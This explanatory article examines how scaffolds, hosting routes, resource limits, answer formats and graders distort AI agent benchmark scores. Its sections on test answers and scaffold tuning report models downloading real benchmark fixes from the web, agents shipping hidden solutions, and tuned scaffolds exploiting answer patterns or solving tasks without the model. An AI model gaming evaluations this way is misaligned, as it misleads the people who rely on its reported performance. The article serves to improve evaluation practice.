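METR, an organisation that tests AI models, usually runs them in its own simple scaffolds. In February 2026 it reported a test of whether these scaffolds understated the models' abilities. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time.

METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with METR's own Triframe for GPT-5. Before each action in Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, and other copies rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action.

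METR resampled its results many times to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests Triframe is better, but the difference is not statistically significant. METR also gave Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the preliminary result barely changed.

The products may have been at a disadvantage. Developers design them for people who check in during the work, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help when there was no user to respond. METR also used plain GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might work better in Codex. In addition, METR compared each product with the simple scaffold that its earlier measurements suggested was better for the model, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5.

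*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 scored 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. MiniMax's eight-point gap is only four tasks, so the true gap could be much larger or zero. Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds nearly the same instructions, which makes the comparison cleaner but removes one way scaffolds normally differ.

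The scaffolds differed in how they failed. OpenHands sometimes submitted a plausible but wrong solution, which Goose and OpenCode never did. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, while OpenCode more often ran out of time. Two scaffolds with the same pass rate can therefore require different amounts of checking by the user.

Vats and Golev's most striking result, that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, is probably an overestimate. With Qwen, Goose's reported 28,142 tokens per solved task is about 13,500 per attempt, or 750 per turn. A scaffold that resends its instructions and the record of earlier turns at every turn would normally use far more, so Goose's counter may omit some of the resent text. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the gap.

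Using 40 times the tokens also wouldn't necessarily cost 40 times as much, because most of an agent's input is text it has sent before, and providers charge less for this. In Liu and Han's price comparison, resent text cost 3% of the normal input price at one vendor and 29% at another.

### What a rerun changes

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated many of the runs unchanged, a control that earlier comparisons lacked. Agents' results vary from run to run, so a difference between two scaffolds means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same scaffold.

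On the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. Four of the models also ran on a larger set of 445 scorable tasks from the same benchmark, where two numbers in a cell are a run and its rerun:

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
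| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |

DeepSeek's results show why the reruns matter. In the first run, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Someone who saw only the second run would have reported a scaffold effect, but over both runs the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

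There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, partly because of the cut-off replies. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, and it kept that lead in a second run. No scaffold was consistently best across the seven models.

The 45-task comparisons are too small to rule out moderate effects. Liu and Han calculate that a test of this size would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. A 445-task test would detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time.

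The same rerun data help to judge the leaderboard gaps. If 13% of outcomes change at random between two runs of a 50-task benchmark, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 5 points (√(0.13/50)). Many gaps of five or ten points could therefore be chance, but gaps of 34 to 48 points are far too large for that.

Scaffolds had a clearer effect on cost, though the size of the effect also depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much per attempt as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in accuracy. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference in cost was 8%.

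A scaffold with short instructions can still use more input tokens if the model takes more steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. If each step added 1,000 tokens to the record and the scaffold resent the whole record every time, mini-SWE-agent would use about 10.0 million input tokens and Claude Code about 7.1 million, despite Claude Code's much longer instructions.

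### Do scaffolds matter more than models?

Zhang and colleagues argue that they often do, at least for long tasks and models of similar ability. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis. Using their notation *B*(*M*, *H*) for a score, they define

scaffold variance = Var_*H*[*B*(*M*, *H*)], averaged over models,

model variance = Var_*M*[*B*(*M*, *H*)], averaged over scaffolds.

According to the thesis, scores often vary at least as much between scaffolds as between models. Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing an agent to a machine with a controller. The model receives only what the scaffold passes to it, so it can recover from an error only if the scaffold reports the error back. A better model makes fewer errors but still depends on the scaffold to report them.

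They tested the thesis on 100 SWE-bench Verified problems, with two runs of each combination:

| | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The minimal scaffold had no retries, checks or way to shorten the record. The improved one added retries and context management, and the full one added checks at each step and a way to return to an earlier state. Scaffold variance was 18.5 squared points, 7.8 times the model variance of 2.4.

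That ratio depends heavily on which models and scaffolds Zhang and colleagues compared. They chose three models for their similar scores on a public leaderboard, which keeps model variance small. They also included a minimal scaffold that lacks most of the useful parts, and without it the ratio falls to about 3.3. Adding a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the others in every scaffold would raise model variance to about 77 and leave scaffold variance at about 18.

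Zhang and colleagues restrict their thesis to comparable models, which would exclude the fourth model. But if "comparable" means having similar scores, the variance due to the model is small almost by definition. They acknowledge that they have no good independent test of comparability, since leaderboard scores also depend on scaffolds.

They also say that an experiment on long tasks, with comparable models, would count against the thesis if model variance were larger than scaffold variance. Liu and Han's data come close to providing such an experiment. Four of their models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview) averaged between 43% and 53% on the 45 hardest tasks. Applying the same formulas to these models' scores gives a model variance of about 31 squared points and a scaffold variance of about 14. This result counts against the thesis, although random variation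 between runs inflates both figures and four models are too few to settle the question.

Other comparisons also give conflicting results. *How good is your harness?* analysed Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that choosing the best scaffold gained about as much as choosing the best model. Liu and Han cite results from Agents' Last Exam in which scores differed by up to 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the model fixed, and by up to 16.8 points across twelve models with the scaffold fixed. Twelve models are likely to have a wider range than five scaffolds even if both matter equally, and most of those scores came from single runs.

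The thesis therefore holds for some sets of models and scaffolds but not others. Its recommendation that evaluators disclose the scaffold has stronger support, because changing the scaffold can reverse a ranking even when the average effect is zero. In Liu and Han's runs on the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat HY4-Preview by an average of 4.5 tasks out of 45 in OpenCode and lost by the same margin in mini-SWE-agent.

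Similar patterns appear outside coding. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on whether they followed banking rules. The five scaffolds' average scores across the models differed by at most 4.8 points. But one Qwen model ranked first in a scaffold with a reviewer, at 93.6%, and last when it had to search for the policy, at 82.1%. The evidence that scaffolds affected the models differently fell just short of statistical significance. *SciWorkBench* (2026) tested four models on scientific work in both Claude Code and Codex, and neither scaffold was consistently better.

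### What explains the disagreement

How much Claude Code improves Claude Opus 4.5's score depends on the scaffold it is compared with. The model scored 35.6 points higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent and 9.5 points higher than with SEAL, but on METR's tasks it did no better than with ReAct.

A large gap often means that the weaker scaffold prevents the model from doing something it otherwise could. The standard scaffold on ARC-AGI-3, for example, discarded the model's private reasoning between moves. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. The model and the scaffold's main design were the same, so most of the 54-point difference came from how well the scaffold was connected to the benchmark. Once a scaffold has adequate tools, keeps the important information and reports errors back,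 further improvements usually raise the score less. METR, Vats and Golev, and Liu and Han all compared scaffolds that were already competent.

The scaffold's effect also depends on the type of task. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, where a fix usually changes a few functions, the strongest Qwen model scored 2.67 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, a difference of eight tasks out of 300. The same model gained 8.8 points on ProgramBench, where it has to rebuild a whole program after studying how the original behaves.

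Hu and colleagues then added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time on ProgramBench:

| Change | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Helpers for this type of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Shortening the record | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All parts together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

The helpers were separate copies of the model that studied the original program's behaviour, compared it with the new version's and reviewed the submission. General-purpose helpers, such as a requirements analyst and a software architect, lowered the score. Shortening the record more than halved the number of prompt tokens but probably removed details the model needed later.

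One ProgramBench task was to rebuild the data-processing tool jq. In mini-SWE-agent, the model ran the original program 133 times to study it, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. With all the new parts, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. In another task, the new parts raised the number of times the model ran the original before it started writing from three to 45. They seem to have helped the model use its effort more sensibly. But Hu and colleagues designed some of these parts for this type of task, so the same scaffold might raise scores less on other types.

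Internet access can also create a false gap between scaffolds. In Liu and Han's early runs, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked access. If only one of two scaffolds has a web tool, part of the difference in scores may come from the model finding the answer online.

### Do stronger models need scaffolds less?

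It seems plausible that weaker models gain more from a good scaffold, because a stronger model can plan, check its work and recover from errors with less help. Epoch AI finds that scaffolds have a particularly large effect on weaker models, and *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reaches the same conclusion on another benchmark, Harness-Bench. *Meta-Harness* (2026) used an automatic search to improve a scaffold for Terminal-Bench 2. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37.6% with the improved scaffold, compared with 29.8% with mini-SWE-agent. The improvement over rival scaffolds was larger for Haiku than for the stronger Opus 4.6.

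Hu and colleagues found a similar trend in SWE-bench Verified's public results. Switching from mini-SWE-agent to another scaffold, OpenHands, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 13.6 points, but the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet's by only 5.5. A stronger model makes fewer errors, so its gain would be smaller even if the scaffold removed the same share of them. But OpenHands also removed a smaller share of the stronger model's errors, 16% compared with 29%. A third scaffold in the same comparison raised the two models' scores by 10.4 and 7.5 points, but removed nearly the same share of errors from each, 22% and 21%.

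This ceiling also makes Liu and Han's result for Opus 5.5 harder to interpret. Its scores in the three scaffolds were within two points of each other, but all were above 93%, where a two-point difference is more than a quarter of the remaining errors.

Starace predicted that stronger models would have smaller scaffold gaps, but rejected the prediction because Opus had the largest gap on Level 2. That conclusion depends on comparisons with ReAct, which had different tools. The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, and the gap between them shrank as the models got stronger, as Starace had predicted. It was 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus. The pattern does not fully hold for other companies' models, since Gemini was stronger than Haiku and Sonnet but had a gap of 11 points, larger than Sonnet's.

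Across 44 pairs, Donahue found that the scaffold gap rose slightly with the model's score on a general index. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent grew from 17.8 points with Sonnet 4 to 35.6 with Opus 4.5. These comparisons show that a better model can gain more from a good scaffold, or that a poor scaffold holds it back more.

Very weak models may not benefit from a scaffold. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a test of three small models in which a minimal scaffold could do worse than a plain prompt. In Hu and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode did little for DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle models more, and added only 0.6 points for the strongest. A model needs some skill to use the tools, but a strong enough model can solve many of these tasks without the extra help.

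On harder tasks, a model must be more capable before a scaffold helps it. In the same study, only the newest models consistently gained from OpenCode on ProgramBench, while weaker ones could not use it well. A stronger model may therefore need less help with an ordinary bug fix but gain more from a scaffold on a project that no earlier model could have managed.

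## Settings that move scores unnoticed

Evaluators know they have changed the test when they swap scaffolds, but scores also change because of settings that results tables rarely list, such as which company hosts the model, how much memory the test machine has, or which rule extracts the answer from a reply. A gain from any of these can be mistaken for a better model or technique.

### Prompt wording and temperature

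For current reasoning models on a simple exam, the wording of the prompt seems to matter little. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That six-point range is 12 of the 198 questions, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied by about as much. The test gave no evidence of a real difference, though it was too small to rule out one of two or three points.

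Older models could be far more sensitive. In Kojima and colleagues' 2022 tests, changing the phrase used to elicit the final answer changed one baseline score by 42 points. Before crediting a new prompt with a gain, an evaluator can run the old prompt several times to see how much its score varies.

### The route to the model

Evaluators usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets programs send it requests. Several companies may host the same open-weight model, and Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA-Diamond depended on the host for every model it tried. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off replies, or enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. Others rejected requests when traffic was heavy. For this experiment, Epoch AI counted a request that kept failing as a wrong answer. Epoch AI avoids doing this in its published scores, but a scaffold that hides errors unintentionally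 counts failed requests as wrong answers too.

In one case, the reasoning-effort setting got lost between the reseller OpenRouter and Amazon's service, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Someone who tested only that route might have concluded that the model gains nothing from extra reasoning.

A host can also change the model itself. Kapoor and colleagues report that Together AI began serving a newer version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day the newer version was released. An evaluator who tested one prompt before the switch and another after it would have attributed any improvement in the model to the second prompt.

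The largest measured effect comes from what the interface leaves out. Many agents reason privately between tool calls, but OpenAI's widely copied Chat Completions interface has no way to send that reasoning back with the next request. The model then starts each step without its earlier plans. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer, tested its M2 model both ways:

| Benchmark | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning dropped | Difference |
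|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

MiniMax was promoting its own interface, and it gives no margins of error, so the two-point difference on SWE-bench Verified may be chance. The 23-point difference is harder to dismiss, and it is consistent with the ARC-AGI-3 results, where the standard scaffold also discarded reasoning between moves.

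Most of these faults show up in the logs. An evaluator can count empty, cut-off and failed replies separately from wrong ones, and can read a request from late in a task to check that it still includes the earlier reasoning. An evaluator can also check a new host by reproducing a known score on it before testing anything else.

### Memory and time limits

An agent's commands run on a real machine, and the machine can run out of memory. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic at first enforced these amounts strictly, so its cluster shut down any task environment that exceeded them, even for a moment. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes what happened when the company ran one Claude model in one scaffold under six configurations, from strict limits to none. It gives figures for three of them:

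| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Raising memory to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the error rate fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the score rose by almost 4, so the drop in errors can explain less than half of the rise. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that generous limits allow and tight ones rule out, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

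Memory limits can affect models differently. On one statistics task, some models first install a full set of data-science packages, which uses up the memory under strict limits before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. On SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources, providing five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, across 227 problems with ten attempts each.

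Anthropic recommends that benchmark developers specify both a guaranteed amount and a hard limit, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. It also recommends being sceptical of leads under three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. In mid-2026, the top two entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard were 0.3 points apart.

Time limits matter for the same reason. Terminal-Bench (2025) asked OpenBlock to resubmit its agent, OB-1, because the first run had not followed the benchmark's time limits. OB-1 ranked first again under the correct limits, so the extra time had not determined its rank, though it may have affected its score.

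### Multiple choice or open answers

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds make models less safe. Six leading models answered safety benchmark questions directly and in three scaffolds, for a total of 62,808 scored answers. Two of the scaffolds changed the average score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate model call and combines the results.

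Gringras then traced what the map-reduce scaffold passed to its separate calls. The calls received the question, but at most 4% of them received the answer options. A version that kept the options recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss.

This led to a second, smaller experiment. Five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and as open questions, for 4,400 answers in total:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open answer | Change |
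|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (not just agreeing with the user) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| BBQ (avoiding social bias) | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On BBQ, about three-quarters of the change came from questions whose passage doesn't contain enough information for an answer. Models pointed this out more often when they could write freely. On MMLU, part of the drop occurred because models could no longer gain points by guessing among the options. A model that knows 76.2% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score 82.2%, which accounts for six of the nine points. The drop on MMLU also makes it unlikely that lenient marking alone explains the open answers' higher safety scores.

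The answer format can reverse a ranking. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in multiple choice (57.1% to 42.1%) but lower with open answers (60.0% to 75.0%).

Gringras concludes that the map-reduce result was mostly a format effect, but open questions raised scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, whereas map-reduce lowered both, TruthfulQA by almost 20 points. More likely, the separate calls worked on an open question while the marking program still expected one of the original letters. The version that kept the answer options is better evidence that much of the drop came from how the scaffold handled the question, not from a change in the models' values. Evaluators can catch this kind of fault by logging the exact text that reaches each call, and can measure the format effect by running a sample of questions with and without the answer options.

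### From the reply to the mark

Suppose a model answers the question about daps and baps like this: "It is tempting to say the answer is (B), but 42 baps equal 70 yaps, and 70 yaps equal 40 daps. The answer is (C)." The correct option is C, but the mark depends on the extraction rule:

| Rule | Letter found | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first "answer is" followed by a letter in brackets | B | Wrong |
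| Take the last one | C | Right |
| Require a last line with "Answer:" and a letter | None | Wrong |

The first rule penalises models that discuss a wrong option before rejecting it, so a prompt that encourages careful reasoning could appear to lower accuracy.

In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a blog post about his study, Gringras describes a faulty pattern for extracting answers from replies that created a 48-point gap on one benchmark. The scores looked normal, and he found the error only by comparing replies with the marks they received. He also recalls a 2024 exercise in which government institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore ran GSM8K on the same model and got different results, which they traced to answer extraction and token limits.

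Marking programs can also accept wrong answers. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives an example from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. An agent had to work out how long a route takes and replied "45 + 8 minutes". WebArena accepted this, although the right answer was 63 minutes.

A quick way to test a scorer is to give it work that deserves no credit. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, using their own benchmark, in which an agent downloads trade records page by page and cleans them. The scorer gave 0.987 to both correct and invented records because it checked the form of the submission and not its contents. An empty file with a tidy report got 0.648. The scaffold also handled retries and removed duplicates, so a script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, compared with 97.5 for Claude and Kimi. Fixing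 the scorer alone left the models tied, but when they also had to do this work themselves, their scores ranged from 0 to 0.974.

### When the grader doesn't run

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found a less visible fault in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. One of its benchmarks is TAU-bench Airline, where an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. Across nine models, scores on the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database were 13 points lower with the leaderboard's generalist scaffold than with a scaffold written for the benchmark. The gap seemed to come from the scaffold's generality.

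TAU-bench grades a conversation only if it ends in a recognised way. The generalist scaffold often sent a closing message and exited without ending the conversation that way, and the leaderboard recorded these ungraded conversations as failures. TAU-bench had graded 98% of the specialised scaffold's conversations but only 51% of the generalist's. When Liu graded the rest from the saved logs, the generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the overall gap between the two scaffolds disappeared.

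Much of that rise comes from tasks that require no change to the database, which an agent can pass by leaving it unchanged. On tasks that do require a change, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. The correction makes the comparison fair, since the other scaffold had benefited from the same lenient rule, but most of the 13 points do not come from bookings the agent handled well.

Liu also found that the leaderboard had counted some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the reported cost in 70 of 134 runs. The maintainers confirmed both problems and added warnings in October 2026, but the archived numbers were still unchanged a month later.

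Updating a grader can move scores too. When Liu re-marked old τ²-bench results with newer software, four files lost between 59 and 82 points. The software did not recognise the mode the agents had run in and rebuilt the test without some of the tools, but gave no error message. Even a correct, announced fix moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Liu recommends that leaderboards publish the share of attempts that reached the grader and the version of the grading software. A score listed as "30%, with 51% graded" would have exposed the TAU-bench problem immediately.

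### Test answers within reach

The solved examples in a prompt are supposed to come from outside the test. Kapoor and colleagues excluded a customer-service scaffold because some of its examples were test tasks. The scaffold came from TAU-bench's official code, and the team had already spent about $1,000 running it.

The leak might not have been detectable from the scores alone. Liu lists the withdrawn results next to those of the specialised scaffold without exemplars. GPT-4.1 scored 51% with the leaked examples and 29% without them, but DeepSeek V3 scored 22% with them and 38% without. Across nine models, the scaffold with the leak averaged only about two points higher. The scaffolds also differ in other ways, so these differences don't measure the effect of the leak.

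Agents with web access can look up answers. In Liu and Han's early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real bug fixes. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%. The effect can be smaller. In NIST's own review of 40 cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5 used an online solution three times, o3 once and the other models never.

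Some developers have put the answers in the scaffold. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* lists several cases. OB-1, the agent with the wrong time limits, later turned out to contain encrypted solutions. Another agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's test files during set-up, which its developer called an accident. A third, ForgeCode, sometimes downloaded a solution from the web and put it in its own instructions. Terminal-Bench now requires a full log of every successful attempt and has an AI judge look for cheating.

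*Glasseek* (2026) counts a leak only if the agent tried to reach a benchmark-related page and a judge model confirms that the returned text closely matches the question. It requires both because searching logs for the benchmark's name alone would produce false alarms.

### Scaffolds tuned on the test

A developer can overfit a scaffold without seeing any answers, by changing it until the public score rises. If scores varied at random as much as they did in Liu and Han's reruns, the best of 20 equally good versions would, on average, score nearly 7 points too high on a 50-task benchmark.

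Software can now do this tuning automatically. One model attempts a set of tasks, a second model reads the logs and edits the scaffold, and the cycle repeats. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, split the resulting gains into three parts. Let *S* be the score on the tuning tasks. They compared the original and tuned scaffolds with two others: the original with as much computing as the tuned one uses, and the tuned one with its benchmark-specific tricks removed. Then

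extra computing = *S*(original, more computing) − *S*(original),

overfitting = *S*(tuned) − *S*(tuned, tricks removed),

remainder = *S*(tuned, tricks removed) − *S*(original, more computing).

The three add up to the total gain. In the 21 cases with a significant gain, overfitting explained an average of 54% of it and extra computing 14%. An AI agent looked for the tricks and people checked its proposals, but they may have missed some, which would inflate the remainder.

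One benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions on research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 tuning questions, one option was that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. That option was the right answer all 21 times. Three different tuning programs found this pattern and wrote it into their scaffolds.

The held-out questions did not expose the trick because they contained the same pattern. With its tuned scaffold, a small Qwen model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that had the special option, but only 22 of the other 71. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, tuning turned the same model's scaffold into a 503-line program that solved every tuning task without calling the model, so the resulting 100% score does not measure Qwen's ability.

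Held-out tasks are still necessary. On SWE-bench Verified, Ding and colleagues found no tricks in the scaffolds tuned for two of the Qwen models, so they attributed none of the gain to tricks. Yet both scaffolds did worse than the original on held-out tasks. In 115 of the 162 runs in *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), the final test score was lower than the best score during tuning.

New kinds of task are a harder test for a tuned scaffold. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) examines one that chose its prompt based on the number and average length of the possible labels. On three new datasets, its coverage with 64 samples was 6, 8 and 11 points lower than the original scaffold's. *Bad Genius* describes a method that searches for valid variations of the benchmark that make a scaffold's gain disappear, then uses them to restrict later changes to the scaffold.

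Some gains from tuning a scaffold carry over to unseen tasks from the same benchmark. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, tuning the scaffold raised GLM-5's score from 47.7% to 57.0% on the tuning tasks and from 42.9% to 57.1% on held-out ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model's held-out score rose only from 48.5% to 50.0%. The held-out Terminal-Bench percentages are consistent with 21 tasks attempted twice each, which would make the 14-point gain six more successful attempts.

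## Designing and reporting a fair comparison

Many of these faults are easier to prevent than to correct. If evaluators settle the question, design, budget and statistical methods before they see any scores, they also can't choose an analysis because it favours one model.

### Start with the claim

It helps to write down the intended claim before running any tests, because different claims need different comparisons. "Model A fixes more bugs than Model B" is a claim about models, while "Product A fixes more bugs per dollar than Product B" is a claim about systems. To test a claim about a technique, such as "Adding a reviewer raises the score", the evaluator has to keep the model fixed and give the version without the reviewer an equal budget.

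Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Agents That Matter* that researchers and buyers need different tests. Their example is NovelQA, a benchmark that gives the model a whole novel and all the questions about it at once. Under those conditions, a system that searches the novel for relevant passages costs about half as much as one that reads the whole text. But real users tend to ask one question at a time, and the system that reads the whole text then has to process the novel again for each question. The search system then costs less than a twentieth as much, with roughly equal accuracy. NovelQA is a reasonable test of models, but a company that used it to choose a product would greatly underestimate the relative cost of reading the whole text.

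A claim about a model also requires the model to do the work being tested. On the trade-records benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a script with no language model scored nearly full marks. They require the scaffold to leave the model the decisions that the benchmark is meant to measure. If it doesn't, the evaluator can return those decisions to the model or report the score as the whole system's.

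### Locked scaffold, grid or best effort

The cheapest way to compare models is to run them all in one locked scaffold. This supports a claim such as "A solved more of these tasks than B in mini-SWE-agent". The danger is that the scaffold suits one of the models. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding models on SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds. These are averages over ten runs for two of the models, at their recommended temperatures:

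| | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |

A test run only in nano-agent would have shown Devstral 2 leading DeepSWE-preview by 32 points, while one run only in R2E-Gym would have shown a tie. DeepSWE-preview's developers trained it in R2E-Gym, which may have helped it a little there. Most of the change comes from Devstral 2, however, whose score dropped 29 points, probably because something in R2E-Gym interfered with its work. An evaluator who saw only the R2E-Gym scores would have had no reason to suspect this, but a short trial in a second scaffold would have revealed it.

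Tuning a scaffold for one model can also bias a comparison. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes Terminus-Kira as a scaffold that its developers tuned for Claude Opus 4.6. On Terminal-Bench 2, switching from the older Terminus-2 to Terminus-Kira raised Opus from 62.9% to 74.7%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 68.5% to 74.8%. Gemini's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 0.1. The original lead amounts to five of the benchmark's 89 tasks, so it could be chance, but the change is in the direction that tuning for Opus would produce.

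In a grid design, evaluators run every model in each of several scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the Binding Constraint Thesis, recommend reporting how much scores vary between models and between scaffolds, the size of the model-scaffold interaction, and how many pairs of models swap places in the ranking when the scaffold changes. *MedicalHarness* adds a separate component for variation between repeated runs. Without repeated runs, evaluators can't tell whether a high score came from luck or from a scaffold that suits the model.

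A grid supports claims about models across the scaffolds it includes, so a poor choice of scaffolds can make the comparison unfair. Devstral 2 averages 49% over the two scaffolds above, which doesn't describe its performance in either. Evaluators should therefore check that each scaffold works properly with each model before averaging the scores. They should also report the separate scores, a recommendation that *Doc2Harness* (2026) attributes to the benchmark Harness-Bench.

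In a best-effort comparison, each model gets its own prompts, tools and scaffold. This design is right for finding out which model can do more, but equal tuning effort is hard to define. Even if an evaluator allows each model 20 candidate set-ups, the same practice tasks and the same amount of money, engineers who have worked with Model A for a year will start with better ideas for it. Google's routing method was unfair in a similar way, because Google tuned it for both models but had developed it on its own model. Epoch AI also warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark itself. The result only supports a claim about the best of the 20 set-ups, not about the most that a model can do.

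### Plot the score against the cost

*AI Agents That Matter* introduced cost-controlled comparison for agents. In 2024, developers of coding agents were competing on accuracy alone on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. Kapoor and colleagues re-ran three leading agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, which run each program on the problem's example tests and revise it if it fails. They compared these agents with much simpler methods, including warming, which just asks the model again, up to five times, and raises the temperature slightly on each try.

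Warming was about as accurate as the best agent, with no significant difference. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The papers introducing the agents had credited their gains to planning, reflection and debugging, but had not tested baselines such as warming. These techniques might still help on tasks harder than HumanEval's.

If retries alone can raise accuracy, ranking agents by accuracy favors whoever spends the most. Kapoor and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against cost and look for the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no alternative beats on both. A mixture of systems counts as an alternative. Suppose one agent solves 50% of tasks at $0.10 per task and another solves 70% at $1.00 per task. Sending half the tasks to each solves 60% at an average of $0.55, so a third agent that solves 58% at $0.60 is not on the frontier.

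Princeton University's *About HAL* cites the 2024 paper as part of the reason for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which lists each run's dollar cost beside its score. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark in HAL, o3 with a tool-using scaffold and o4-mini with a plain prompt both scored 9.2%, but the first run cost $111.11 and the second $1.74. Liu found that HAL had doubled some of its recorded costs, but doubling could not explain a 64-fold difference.

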